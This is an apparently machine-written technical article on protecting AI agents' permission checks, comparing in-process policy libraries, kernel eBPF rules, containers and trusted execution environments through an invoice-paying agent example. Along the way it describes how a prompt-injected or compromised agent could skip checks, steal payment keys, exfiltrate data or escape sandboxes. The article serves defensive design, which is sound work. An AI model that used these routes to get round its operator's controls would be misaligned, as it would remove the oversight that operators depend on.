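# Hardware-isolated permission checks for AI agents: trusted execution environments and other ways to protect the policy layer from a compromised agent

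## Agents, permission checks and trusted execution environments

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it call tools, run code and use accounts. Agents can move money and change files, so the people who deploy them usually set a policy that limits what they can do. A permission check tests whether the policy allows an action before the action takes effect. The check is often a few lines of code inside the agent's own program, so anyone who takes control of that program can switch off the check.

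Engineers have proposed several places to put the check where the agent's program cannot reach it, including the operating system's kernel, a separate machine, and a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a region of execution whose memory and processor state the hardware shields from other software on the machine. Early TEEs appeared in mobile devices, where they protect data such as cryptographic keys and fingerprints. Cloud providers now offer them to customers who do not want to trust the owner of the computer. Using a TEE to hold an agent to its limits is a newer idea, in which the TEE protects the permission check from the agent rather than a customer's program from the computer's owner.

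### One payment, from the model to the bank

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its invoices. The agent reads a mailbox and can call a payment tool, which takes a payee and an amount. The company's policy is "only listed payees, at most $500 each". An invoice for $320 arrives from a paper supplier on the list.

A language model can only output text, so it cannot make the payment itself. It writes a short piece of text in an agreed format that names the payment tool, the supplier and the sum. The harness, which is the program around the model, reads that text and turns it into a tool call. The permission check usually happens at this point. The harness looks up the payee, compares the amount with the $500 limit, and either refuses or continues. If it continues, it attaches a credential, such as an API key (a secret string that identifies the company to the payment service), and asks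 the operating system to open a network connection. The operating system passes the data to a network device, which on a rented cloud machine is usually also software, run by the cloud provider. The request then goes to the payment service, which verifies the key and moves $320. The reply returns by the same route, and the harness adds it to the text that the model reads before its next step.

Agents affect the real world mainly through tool calls, as Forough, Kogias and Haddadi note in *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents. The payment service receives a valid key and a well-formed request, but nothing in the request shows whether anyone compared the amount with the policy's threshold of 500. The policy is enforced only if that comparison runs as written and nobody can use the key without it.

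The enforcer is the component that checks an action and then carries it out or refuses it. In the simple agent above, the enforcer is part of the harness, but it can also run separately. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's OpenShell, a runtime for agents, splits the work. A small process called the broker starts the agent and intercepts every connection the agent tries to open. It forwards each attempt to a supervisor that runs apart from the agent. The supervisor compares the attempt with the policy, adds the credential and opens the real connection itself. The steps are the same as before, but the supervisor now makes the decision and holds the credential outside the agent's program. How much protection this adds depends on what separates the two programs.

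### Processes, kernels and hosts

A process is a running program, and its address space is the memory it can refer to. The processor translates every address a process uses into a location in physical memory, using tables that the kernel maintains. One process's tables normally don't map to another's private memory, but there is no such separation within a single process. The invoice agent's text parser, plug-ins, payee list and API key all lie in one address space, so hostile code anywhere in the process can read them and arrange to overwrite them.

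The kernel is the core of the operating system and runs in a privileged mode of the processor. Ordinary programs make system calls to the kernel to reach files and the network. Because the kernel writes the address tables, it can also read and change the memory of every ordinary process on the machine.

Many machines are virtual. A hypervisor divides one physical computer among several virtual machines, or guests, each with its own kernel, and controls another set of tables that determines which physical memory each guest gets. The host is the physical machine's operating system and hypervisor together. According to Intel's product documentation, the host has full access to its guests' memory in traditional virtualization.

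So the host controls the guest kernels, and each guest kernel controls its processes. A check is no safer than the layers beneath it. Its trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. "Trusted" means only that the protection may fail if the component does. The TCB of a check inside the harness includes the harness with all its libraries, the kernel, the hypervisor, the firmware and the processor. A flaw in any of these could undo a comparison with 500.

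*Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, describes the traditional Linux assumption that the main attacker is in user space, among the ordinary processes, and the kernel generally treats data from there as untrusted. Confidential computing, the industry's name for protecting data in use with TEEs, adds the host as a potential attacker, since it may misbehave towards its guest.

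### Four levels of compromise

An adversary may control an agent from the outset, or may take it over through untrusted input, a malicious tool or the model's own behaviour. For a permission check, how the adversary gained control matters less than how much of the machine they control. Four levels of control are worth distinguishing.

1. The adversary misleads the model but runs no code. A forged invoice contains an instruction to send $480 to a new account, and the model, which has no dependable way to tell its user's instructions from those in a document, produces the tool call. The harness is intact, so the check runs and refuses: the account is not on the list.
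2. The adversary runs code in the agent's process. That code shares an address space with the check and the API key, so it can skip the check and pay anyone.
3. The adversary controls the kernel of the agent's machine. Moving the check and the key into a second process on that machine no longer helps, because the kernel can read and rewrite that process as well.
4. The adversary also controls the host. If the company had moved the check into a second, ordinary virtual machine on the same computer, the host could now read the key there and alter the check.

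From level 2 upwards, the agent is compromised, meaning that the adversary fully controls its process. At level 1 the check still works, but a forged invoice for $480 in the name of a listed payee would pass it.

The step from level 1 to level 2 can be very short. Many agents have a tool that runs code the model writes. If the harness runs that code in its own process, or gives it write access to the harness's files, an attacker who misleads the model with an invoice can also get code into the harness. Levels 3 and 4 require a flaw or misconfiguration lower in the system, or a dishonest operator, but Abdollahi and colleagues treat them as practical threats. They cite an OpenAI report of several agents that escaped different sandboxes during training, and they assume an adversary who controls the kernel of the agent's virtual machine and may collude with the host.

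Forough and colleagues instead sort adversaries by who they are: an external attacker who plants malicious text, another tenant on the same cloud machine, the operator of the infrastructure, and a compromised agent. The external attacker matches level 1, and the operator has the capabilities that level 4 adds. Their compromised agent, however, works in a team of agents, where it forges messages and plants false context in shared memory. Their scheme has no class for an agent that attacks the enforcer on its own machine, which is the problem at levels 2 and 3. That is reasonable for a survey about protecting agents' secrets, but a defence can do well against all four adversaries and still leave the permission check open to the agent.

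### What the hardware isolates

A TEE is an exception to the rule that lower layers can read everything above them. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body of chip makers and cloud providers, defines a TEE as an environment in which unauthorized parties cannot view or alter data in use, or alter the code that runs there. These parties may include the host operating system, the hypervisor, the system administrators and the owner of the hardware.

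Existing processors draw the protection boundary at two different sizes. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect an enclave, a region inside the address space of one process. Costan and Devadas (2016), in *Intel SGX Explained*, summarise the aim as keeping a computation intact and private on a computer whose kernel and hypervisor may be malicious. Baumann, Peinado and Hunt, in *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven*, explain the mechanism. The operating system still manages the address tables, but on each access to an enclave page the processor confirms that it is executing enclave code, that the page belongs to a reserved area of physical memory, and that this enclave mapped the page at this address with these permissions. When enclave data leaves the processor's caches for main memory, the processor encrypts it and adds an integrity code, so that loading the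 data later causes a fault if anyone has modified it. Outside code can enter an enclave only at defined points. Enclave code can read and write the rest of its process's memory, but the rest of the process cannot access the enclave.

An enclave is awkward to program because it has no kernel of its own. It relies on the untrusted operating system for files and network connections, and the operating system may return false data. If an enforcer in an enclave read its payee list from an unprotected file, for example, the operating system could add a name to the list. Haven reduces this reliance by placing a library version of Windows inside the enclave, and it validates and encrypts the data that still passes between the enclave and the operating system.

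A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) isolates an entire guest system, including its kernel. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) all support confidential VMs. AMD's first version encrypted the guest's memory, and the next also protected the processor registers. SEV-SNP, introduced with AMD's 2021 server chips, added protection against tampering with memory. TDX gives each protected guest its own encryption keys, which the hardware manages. In Arm's design, a small layer of trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor manages the guest's memory tables instead of the hypervisor.

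The main advantage of a confidential VM is that it runs ordinary software with little or no change. However, its TCB is larger, because it includes the guest kernel and everything else the enforcer depends on. Forough and colleagues add that TDX offers little structure for separating functions from one another inside the VM. The guest kernel also has its usual power over the guest's processes. A company could therefore put just the $500 comparison and the payment key in an enclave, or run a complete Linux system, including the enforcer, in a confidential VM. If it uses the VM, it should keep everything it distrusts outside.

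On all these platforms the host still allocates memory and processor time, so it can slow or stop a TEE. This is tolerable for a permission check if the enforcer holds the only copy of the payment key, because stopping the enforcer then stops the payments. Sources disagree on how far TEEs protect against an attacker with physical access. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts eavesdropping on the memory bus among the attacks within scope, whereas the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes TEEs as designed against software attackers only. Researchers have also broken the isolation in practice.

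### Attestation

The host loads the initial software into a TEE, so it could load a doctored enforcer whose limit is $50,000. Isolation alone gives outsiders no way to detect this, but attestation lets a remote party check which program the hardware is isolating. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe an attester that produces evidence about itself, a verifier that appraises the evidence, and a relying party that acts on the result. In the invoice example, the attester is the TEE that holds the enforcer. The company, which has the payment key and must decide whether to hand it over, is both the verifier and the relying party.

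The procedure starts with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software and configuration that the host loads. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, gives AMD's rule in slightly simplified form. For each page of memory the firmware updates a running digest *D*:

*D*(new) = Hash(*D*(old) ‖ page ‖ metadata)

The sign ‖ means the firmware joins the pieces end to end before hashing them. If the host changes even one byte of any page, the final digest changes.

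The verifier then sends a random challenge, and the trusted hardware signs a report containing both the challenge and the measurement. On AMD's platform, the software inside the TEE can also fill a 64-byte field of the report with its own data, such as the hash of a public key it has just generated. The chip derives the signing key from a secret unique to it and the version numbers of its firmware, and AMD issues a certificate for the key.

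To verify the report, the company traces the certificates back to the manufacturer, compares the measurement with the value it expects for the genuine enforcer, and confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, so that an old report can't pass for a new one. If everything matches, the company encrypts the payment key so that only the holder of the matching private key, inside the TEE, can read it. The enforcer cannot make payments until it receives the payment key, and a modified copy never receives it because its measurement doesn't match.

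Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested the signing and verifying steps on a working agent. They ran it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves together with a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's replies and can screen its tool calls. They altered a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the signed report in a hundred, and the agent's reply in another hundred. Verification caught every alteration. A report took about 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify, compared with two to three seconds for the model's reply. The tampering was simple, and the team assumed that Amazon's hypervisor and signing keys were trustworthy.

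The initial measurement describes a TEE as it was at launch, and Abdollahi and colleagues state that attestation does not prove that the measured software remains uncompromised. The initial measurement also covers only what the host loaded at launch, so if the enforcer reads its $500 limit from a file afterwards, the measurement is the same whatever the file contains. Arm CCA has additional measurements that software can extend at run time, and a company could use these to record the policy, or it could send the policy over an authenticated channel after attestation succeeds.

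### Protection from the host and protection from the agent

TEEs are designed to protect a workload from its host. Baumann and colleagues call this goal "the inverse of sandboxing" because their design protects one program from the rest of the system, whereas a sandbox protects the rest of the system from a suspect program. Forough and colleagues likewise name the malicious infrastructure operator as the primary adversary that confidential computing addresses. A permission check for an AI agent must instead be protected from the agent, which is itself the workload.

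Putting an agent in a TEE therefore does not by itself protect its permission check from a compromised agent. Suppose the company moves the whole invoice agent, with harness, check and key, into one confidential VM. The host can no longer read the key, but an adversary at level 2 still can, because the code and the key are still in the same process. Attestation will also still succeed, because the right software was there at launch. Forough and colleagues sketch this arrangement, with the agent's core, its credentials and its tool-policy checks inside one attested boundary, and it is a sound defense against a malicious cloud operator. Abdollahi and colleagues use nearly the same arrangement as an example of a flawed design, because an agent that takes over the shared VM can also reach the supervisor.

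Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail has this weakness. Their agent shares an enclave with the guardrail, and the measurement does not cover the agent, so an agent that found a way to execute arbitrary commands inside the enclave could bypass the screening. They suggest admitting the agent only as prompts, with no executable parts. That would limit the adversary to level 1, but it would also exclude agents that bring their own code. Their main worry was a developer who advertises a guardrail but does not run it, and a shared enclave is mostly sufficient to address that.

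The same hardware can protect the permission check if the enforcer runs in its own TEE. The processor then keeps the agent, the agent's kernel and the host out of the enforcer's memory, so the isolation is meant to hold at levels 3 and 4 as well. The invoice agent has to send its payment request to the enforcer's TEE, and the payment key never enters memory that the agent can read.

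## The argument from security theory: why the check must sit outside the agent's process

Long before AI agents existed, security engineers worried that a program could tamper with the checks meant to constrain it. In 1972 a panel advising the US Air Force studied computers shared by many people, some of whom lacked clearance for everything stored there. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports that the panel's main concern was a malicious user who has legitimate access and can write and run programs. Such a user might change the operating system so that it skips the security controls. An agent that can run code is in much the same position as that user.

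### The reference monitor

The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user behind the attempt may do. The list works like a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. For the invoice agent, the cell under "payment service" would contain "pay listed payees, at most $500 each". Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the comparing:

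1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must always invoke it. Security engineers call this complete mediation.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the system suspends complete mediation for some programs, Anderson counts those programs as part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that restriction switched off, even when working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it. The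 panel also put little weight on failed break-in tests, and Anderson argued that if testers find no flaw, the system's security is still unknown.

Nearly three decades later, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gave monitors of this kind a mathematical form. A monitor is an automaton with a state and a set of rules, which runs alongside the program it watches. Imagine that the company adds a daily limit of $2,000 to its policy. The monitor's state is then *t*, the total paid so far that day, and its rule for a payment of amount *a* to payee *p* is:

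if *p* is on the list, *a* ≤ 500 and *t* + *a* ≤ 2,000, allow the payment and set *t* to *t* + *a*

Schneider's monitor terminates the program when no rule permits the next step. *More Enforceable Security Policies* extends the theory to monitors that suppress a single action and let the program continue, which is closer to how a permission check blocks a tool call.

A monitor of Schneider's type can only enforce a policy if every violation shows up within a finite part of a single run. For a run σ that breaks the policy P, this means:

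¬P(σ) ⇒ there is some *i* such that ¬P(σ[..*i*])

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of the run. A $900 payment meets the condition at the step where the agent attempts it. "Every supplier eventually gets paid" does not, because an unpaid supplier might still get paid later.

Even for a suitable policy, the monitor must see every relevant step, and the program must be unable to write to the monitor's state or rules. A program that can reset *t* to zero can exceed the daily limit without changing the company's rule.

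### A policy library in the agent's process

Many agents get their permission checks from a library that runs inside the harness. One example is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project released in April 2026, whose limits Microsoft documents in some detail. Its policy engine checks each tool call against rules in configuration files before the tool runs. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit attaches to hooks that agent frameworks already provide, such as callbacks in LangChain and middleware in Microsoft's own framework. A developer could give the invoice agent a policy file with the payee list and the $500 limit, and the framework would call the policy engine before each payment.

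Microsoft's *Architecture* (version 4.0.0 documentation) places the enforcement boundary at the Python interpreter, the program that runs the agent's Python code. The harness, its plug-ins and the policy engine therefore share one process. Once hostile code runs in that process, this arrangement meets none of Anderson's three requirements.

The check is not tamper-proof, because the hostile code shares an address space with the payee list, the payment key, the comparison itself and the harness code that calls it. Python makes tampering easy because running code can replace one function with another, as programmers routinely do in testing. The logs are in the same memory, at least until the harness sends them elsewhere. The toolkit chains its log entries together with hashes so that later edits show up, but code that controls the process can record false entries in the first place. Microsoft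 also recommends an external append-only store, which protects entries that have already left the process.

Making the policy engine's memory read-only would not be enough, because code in a process shares rights as well as memory. The kernel grants access to files and the network to the process as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish a connection requested by the payment tool after a check from one requested by a plug-in without a check.

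For the same reason, the library cannot guarantee complete mediation. It checks an action only if the harness calls it, and hostile code can go straight to the kernel. Complete mediation can also fail without an attacker. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that if a developer installs the toolkit but loads no policies, it allows every action, while its dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". If an error occurs during evaluation, however, the toolkit denies the action. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* adds that a tool registered under an unexpected name can slip past rules that refer to tools by name. Microsoft recommends a strict mode for production that denies anything the policy does not explicitly allow. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the documentation for an integration with another agent framework, says that actions are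 denied by default when no policy matches. Developers can thus change the default without moving the check.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a newer module, addresses missed calls to the permission check. It criticises current practice for scattering enforcement across prompts, callbacks and application code, and proposes a single portable description of how policies apply during an agent's run. This should help developers who would otherwise forget to call the check somewhere, but it does not stop hostile code in the same process from avoiding the call.

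The toolkit also fails the size requirement. The policy engine may be small, but its trusted computing base includes anything that can write to its memory, such as the interpreter, the agent framework, every plug-in and any code the model writes for itself. Microsoft reports more than 9,500 tests across the toolkit, but these are evidence about the toolkit's own code and provide little evidence about what a plug-in might do to it.

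Some of the toolkit's vocabulary can make the separation sound stronger than it is. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes four "execution rings", named after the privilege levels of a processor. An agent's ring depends on its trust score, and the post compares a blocked agent to an ordinary program trying to access kernel memory. But the processor enforces kernel memory protection, while the toolkit's own software enforces the rings. Microsoft's architecture page describes the operating-system language as a metaphor. For high-security deployments, it recommends a separate container for each agent, with the policy middleware inside. The container helps protect the rest of the machine from the agent, but the agent and the check still share a process.

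### Five places for the check

The following table compares five placements for the invoice company's check. Each level of compromise includes the powers of the levels before it. "Holds" means the adversary cannot pay an unlisted payee or send more than $500 at a time. The table assumes that the isolation works as designed and that, in the placements outside the agent's process, the enforcer has the only copy of the payment key and the agent has no other route to the payment service. In the last column, the host is dishonest but the customer's agent is behaving normally.

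| Where the check runs | Level 1: misled model | Level 2: code in the agent's process | Level 3: agent's kernel | Level 4: kernel and host | Host alone, agent intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same process as the agent | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Separate process, same machine | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Kernel of the agent's machine | Coarse rules only | Coarse rules only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
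| Same TEE and same process as the agent | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Separate TEE | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The kernel can detect that the agent is connecting to the payment service, but the payee and the amount are usually inside an encrypted message that it doesn't normally read. Schneider argues more generally that operating-system concepts are a coarse basis for stating what a program needs, so policies written in those terms are often approximate. The kernel is better suited to blocking the agent's other routes, while a separate process checks the payments.

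The row for a shared TEE assumes that the whole agent runs inside one confidential VM. The VM protects the check from the host but not from the agent, because the processor isolates the VM only as a whole. If the agent and the enforcer ran as separate processes in the VM, the check would hold at level 2, because the guest kernel would isolate them from each other. The check would still fail at level 3, because the TEE does not protect the processes from a kernel inside it.

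Microsoft's *ADR 0010* (2026), a design document with the status "proposed", would run the agent itself inside a TEE. It addresses a compromised host that steals an agent's signing key and then poses as the agent from another machine. A key service would release the signing key only into an SEV-SNP environment that passes attestation. The signed evidence would also be tied to the agent's identifier, so an attacker could not reuse it for a different agent. This is a reasonable defence against the host, but the proposal does not move the policy engine. Hostile code that took over the agent inside the TEE could still request signatures with the protected key.

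A separate TEE protects the check in every column. At level 4, the host could submit its own payment requests if the enforcer doesn't authenticate the agent, but the enforcer would still check each request against the payee list and the limit.

### Credentials and other routes

The table's assumptions about the payment key and other routes matter as much as the hardware. A separate enforcer can hold an agent to a policy only if the agent has no usable credential for the protected resource and no other route to it. Each condition covers cases the other misses.

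- If the company puts the enforcer in its own TEE but leaves a copy of the payment key in the agent's settings, a compromised agent with network access can send a valid payment request directly. The TEE works perfectly and the $500 limit has no effect.
- If the company removes the key but leaves the network open, the payments are safe, because the payment service rejects requests without a key. The agent can still send the company's supplier list to any website that accepts uploads without a login.
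- If the agent keeps the key and its only route is through the enforcer, the enforcer can refuse bad payments that it can read. The agent may nonetheless be able to put the key in a permitted email, and the recipient can use it from another machine.

The company also has to consider credentials that the agent could obtain later. If the payment service sends password-reset links to the mailbox that the invoice agent reads, the agent may be able to get access that nobody meant to give it.

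Finding every route is hard. Schneider gives the example of a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The policy works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program could transmit a message, and some of these may be deep inside the system.

The toolkit's sidecar, a second container that runs beside the agent, moves the check out of the agent's process but does not achieve complete mediation. Microsoft's *Integration Tiers* states that the sidecar does not intercept tool calls automatically. The layer that coordinates the agent's work has to request a decision from it, and an agent that bypasses this layer also bypasses the check. Microsoft calls this a deliberate design choice and lists automatic interception as future work. An operator could prevent this bypass by blocking the agent's direct network access and giving the credentials to a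 gateway that always requests a decision from the sidecar.

The toolkit also does not track which credentials an agent holds. In an example from Microsoft, an agent receives an email token for one task and still has it during the next, which involves no email. An attacker who takes over the agent during the second task also gets access to the email account. Microsoft suggests short-lived credentials, but a stolen token still works until it expires.

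Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock to meet both conditions by putting the enforcer in its own confidential VM. The agent's VM has no network or storage device that it can use on its own. The enforcer keeps the user's credentials, so an agent that reached the network another way would still lack them.

### Hardening inside one process

Engineers can also build barriers within a process. This is a serious alternative at level 2 and avoids some of the overhead of switching between processes, but each technique depends on assumptions about the code it confines.

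Software fault isolation edits a program before it runs, inserting instructions that check or adjust memory addresses so that the program never accesses memory outside its allotted region. An inlined reference monitor extends the idea to other policies by inserting the monitor's rules before each relevant step. Schneider describes prototypes for Intel machine code and the Java virtual machine. They keep the monitor's state in variables that only the inserted code can access, and they halt the program if it attempts a forbidden step. Sharing a process with the monitor therefore does not by itself let a compromised program switch the monitor off.

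The protection depends on the editing tool being correct and processing every piece of confined code. For an agent, that includes code the model writes during a task and compiled libraries that a plug-in loads. Schneider also discusses proof-carrying code, an alternative that requires each program to come with a proof that it obeys the policy. A checker verifies the proof before the program runs, so that policy doesn't need to be monitored at run time. This works best for simple properties that a compiler can prove automatically, and the requirement would be hard to meet for scripts that a model writes during a task.

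Memory protection keys, a feature of some Intel and AMD processors, divide the pages of a process into up to 16 groups. A processor register controls which groups the running thread may read or write, and a program can change that register with one fast instruction, without calling the kernel. A harness could keep the payee list and the payment key in a group that is accessible only while the check is running. However, any code in the process can use the instruction that opens the group. The confined code must therefore contain no usable copy of that instruction, which again means inspecting code before it runs.

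CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, assumes less about the confined code. It replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which are pointers that carry bounds and permissions. The hardware checks the bounds and permissions every time code uses a capability, and code can narrow a capability but cannot forge or widen one. The confined code can therefore be arbitrary machine code, as long as it never receives a capability that reaches the enforcer's memory. The practical obstacle is that CHERI needs processors that support it and software adapted to it.

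Protection keys and CHERI restrict access to memory, so the developer also has to restrict which system calls the confined code can make. Otherwise that code could open a network connection or change the policy file on disk without touching the enforcer's memory. All these barriers depend on the kernel to some degree, and none is designed to keep out a hostile kernel at level 3.

For most current agents, confining the untrusted code is probably easier than protecting the check from it. A harness can run the model's scripts in a WebAssembly runtime, which applies the idea of software fault isolation to a portable code format, and give them access only to the tools they need. The harness and its plug-ins must still be trusted, but the model's code can no longer freely access the harness's memory.

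### When an in-process check is enough

In the 1972 study, Anderson accepted a check inside an application in some circumstances. He thought a secure database query system could be built on existing machines if the check was part of the query system and covered every reference to the data, and if users had no way to write general-purpose programs. The main remaining risk was that someone had planted a hidden way to suspend the controls, either in the query system or in the software beneath it. Anderson therefore wanted everyone who designed or maintained that software to be trustworthy.

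An agent with a small, fixed set of tools is in a similar position. If the invoice agent can read a mailbox and request payments but cannot run code, install plug-ins or edit its own files, a malicious invoice gets the adversary only to level 1, where a correct in-process check still works. Flaws in the harness and malicious libraries remain a risk, as hidden controls were for Anderson.

Such a check is much better than an instruction to the model. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes an internal test in which safety instructions in the prompt were the only safeguard. Of the 45 adversarial prompts, more than one in four led to a policy violation; the test also included 15 valid prompts. The test was small and Microsoft designed it, so the rate may not apply to other agents, but a company would not want a payment limit that fails anywhere near that often.

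A check close to the application can also read the tool's name, the payee and the amount before the harness encrypts anything, and it can take account of what the agent has done earlier in the task. Schneider makes a similar case for policies that depend on an application's own state, because they can separate necessary from unnecessary actions more finely than rules about files and connections. An enforcer outside the process has to receive this information in the request or track it separately, and it should not accept what a compromised agent reports without verifying it.

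Running the check inside the agent's process is faster, but the time saved is usually small compared with the time a model takes to reply. Microsoft says the toolkit evaluates policy in less than 0.1 milliseconds, and that this is the full overhead when a single agent and the check run in one process. When several agents communicate over a network, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds per governed interaction, mostly because of cryptography and network delays. Jin and colleagues measured two to three seconds for a model's reply, so even 50 milliseconds would add only about 2 percent. The difference matters more for agents that make thousands of small file operations between replies.

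Microsoft classifies the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not kernel or hardware isolation, and recommends using it with containers and network restrictions. The evidence supports this description, since the toolkit can stop a misled model from making a forbidden tool call but needs other protections once an attacker runs code beside it.

The toolkit's creator, Imran Siddique, has since argued for hardware enforcement. The abstract of a June 2026 talk, published by the confidential-computing conference CC Summit (2026), says that policy engines, credentials and audit logs all share the agent's trust boundary, so compromising the runtime removes every control. This is true of a library inside the agent's process, but the abstract overstates the problem by applying it to all existing agent governance. A software enforcer in a separate process can survive a compromise at level 2, and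 the case for a TEE rests on adversaries who reach the kernel or the host. CC Summit's speaker page lists Siddique as an executive at Opaque Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, so he also has a commercial interest in the question.

The same page announces two attestation standards, TRACE and Agent Manifest, intended to provide hardware-backed proof of what an agent decided and under which policy. This proof can help an auditor after a payment, but preventing the payment requires an enforcer that controls the key. *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), a developer preview launched at the conference, is closer to such an enforcer. It is a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules and can run inside a TEE that the agent cannot reach. The invoice company would still have to take the payment key away from the agent and block its direct route to the payment service.

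## Enforcement by the kernel, a container or a separate service: systems and their record

An operator can use Linux features to take credentials away from an agent and block its direct routes, without special hardware. Several teams have built controls for agents on these features. The controls do fairly well in tests where an agent makes a mistake or follows a bad instruction. In 2026, however, agents escaped from containers and virtual machines, some through flaws in the isolating software and others through a route that an operator had left open.

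### Rules inside the kernel: ActPlane

A harness can check only the tool calls that pass through it. If the invoice agent writes a script that edits the payee list and then asks to run it, the harness receives only a request to run a script, but the kernel handles the write to the payee list itself. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the rules in the kernel.

ActPlane uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets a privileged user load small programs into the kernel, where they run whenever a chosen event occurs. A privileged process loads ActPlane's engine and the operator's rules before the agent starts, and the agent cannot change either. The engine checks file accesses, network connections and program launches by the agent and every process the agent starts. Depending on the rule, it refuses the operation, kills the process just after the operation, or only sends the agent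 a message. The agent can add rules for itself and its sub-agents but cannot weaken the operator's.

Some policies depend on earlier events, such as "nothing that has read the supplier list may contact an outside address". ActPlane enforces these with labels. If the supplier list carries a label, any process that reads the list acquires the label, and so does any file that the process later writes. Whenever information flows from object *a* to object *b*, the engine updates the labels of *b*:

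*L*(*b*) ← *L*(*b*) ∪ *L*(*a*)

A rule can then forbid any process with that label from making outside connections. Labels accumulate and do not expire, so in a long session the rules can eventually block ordinary work.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 190 traces of coding work, built around 38 rules from real projects. ActPlane detected 77 percent of the violations, compared with 34 to 40 percent for three systems that check tool calls. Most of the difference came from violations inside scripts and other programs. They also tested ActPlane on 361 workplace tasks that lead an agent towards an unsafe action, such as sending out credentials. Without ActPlane, the agent took the unsafe action in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of those, using rules that a model had written from the task descriptions alone. It also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without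 it, so some rules were too broad.

Some of the 28 failures, such as a harmful chat message, involved nothing the kernel could catch. In others, the agent achieved a prohibited result through a service whose operations ActPlane did not observe, which is a failure of complete mediation.

The results show how many routes the rules cover, but they give little evidence of how well the engine resists an attack, because the agents in these tests were not trying to break ActPlane. Zheng and colleagues exclude a compromised kernel from their threat model, so ActPlane is a defence at level 2 but not at level 3. It also does not inspect the contents of files or messages, and the company would still need another enforcer for its $500 limit.

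### A second kernel in front of the first: gVisor and ClawLess

ActPlane can refuse a system call, but Linux carries out the calls that ActPlane allows, and a flaw in Linux may let the agent take over the kernel. Ordinary containers have the same weakness. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the machine's files, processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel. Google's gVisor imitates the Linux kernel in an ordinary program and handles most of a container's system calls itself, so the agent's code has much less contact with the real kernel.

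Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, propose to combine gVisor with eBPF programs that examine every system call. They assume that an agent will eventually turn malicious and that it can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism. Their policy language allows rules that tighten as the agent works. If *f* is a sensitive file and *s* is an outgoing connection, one such rule is:

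Read ∈ *P*(*f*, Agent, *t*) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ *P*(*s*, Agent))

*P* stands for the agent's permissions and □ means "from then on", so an agent that reads *f* at time *t* may never again write to *s*. Under this rule, the invoice agent could visit suppliers' websites only until it opened the company's bank statements. Other rules let the agent refer to a credential without reading it, and send downloaded scripts to another sandbox with no more permissions than the agent has.

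Lu and colleagues call these policies formally verified, meaning that a solver checks that a given configuration satisfies the stated rules. This would catch a developer's mistake such as allowing the agent to run downloaded scripts directly. The solver does not check gVisor or the eBPF programs. Lu and colleagues assume that these and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, although they concede that no such software or hardware exists. The assumption fits poorly with their premise that the agent can attack anything.

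Lu and colleagues also do not explain how ClawLess would stop a forbidden system call before it takes effect. ClawLess attaches its checks to the event that marks the start of a system call. ActPlane uses hooks of this type only to observe, or to kill a process afterwards, and relies on a different set of kernel hooks to refuse an operation in advance. Lu and colleagues report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well ClawLess performs.

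Their case for gVisor rests on counts of vulnerabilities published over ten years: 37 in Docker, the standard container software, and one in user-space kernels such as gVisor. Such counts partly reflect how many people use and examine each product. Abdollahi and colleagues cite published flaws in gVisor's network code and errors in the part of Linux that checks whether an eBPF program is safe to load.

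### A container around each tool: AgentBound

Many agents get their tools from separate programs called MCP servers, which connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol. A server on the user's machine usually runs with all the permissions of the agent that started it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead puts each server in its own Docker container. A manifest lists the general permissions the server needs, such as reading files or using the network, and the user approves particular folders and addresses. The invoice agent's mail tool could then contact only the company's mail host.

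Few developers would write manifests by hand, so the team had a model generate them for 296 popular servers. They report that developers found 80.9 percent of the manifests correct, but that corresponds to 17 favourable answers out of 21, and roughly three-quarters of the 96 projects contacted did not reply. Better evidence comes from a comparison with hand-written manifests for 48 servers, which matched the model's on 96.5 percent of individual permissions.

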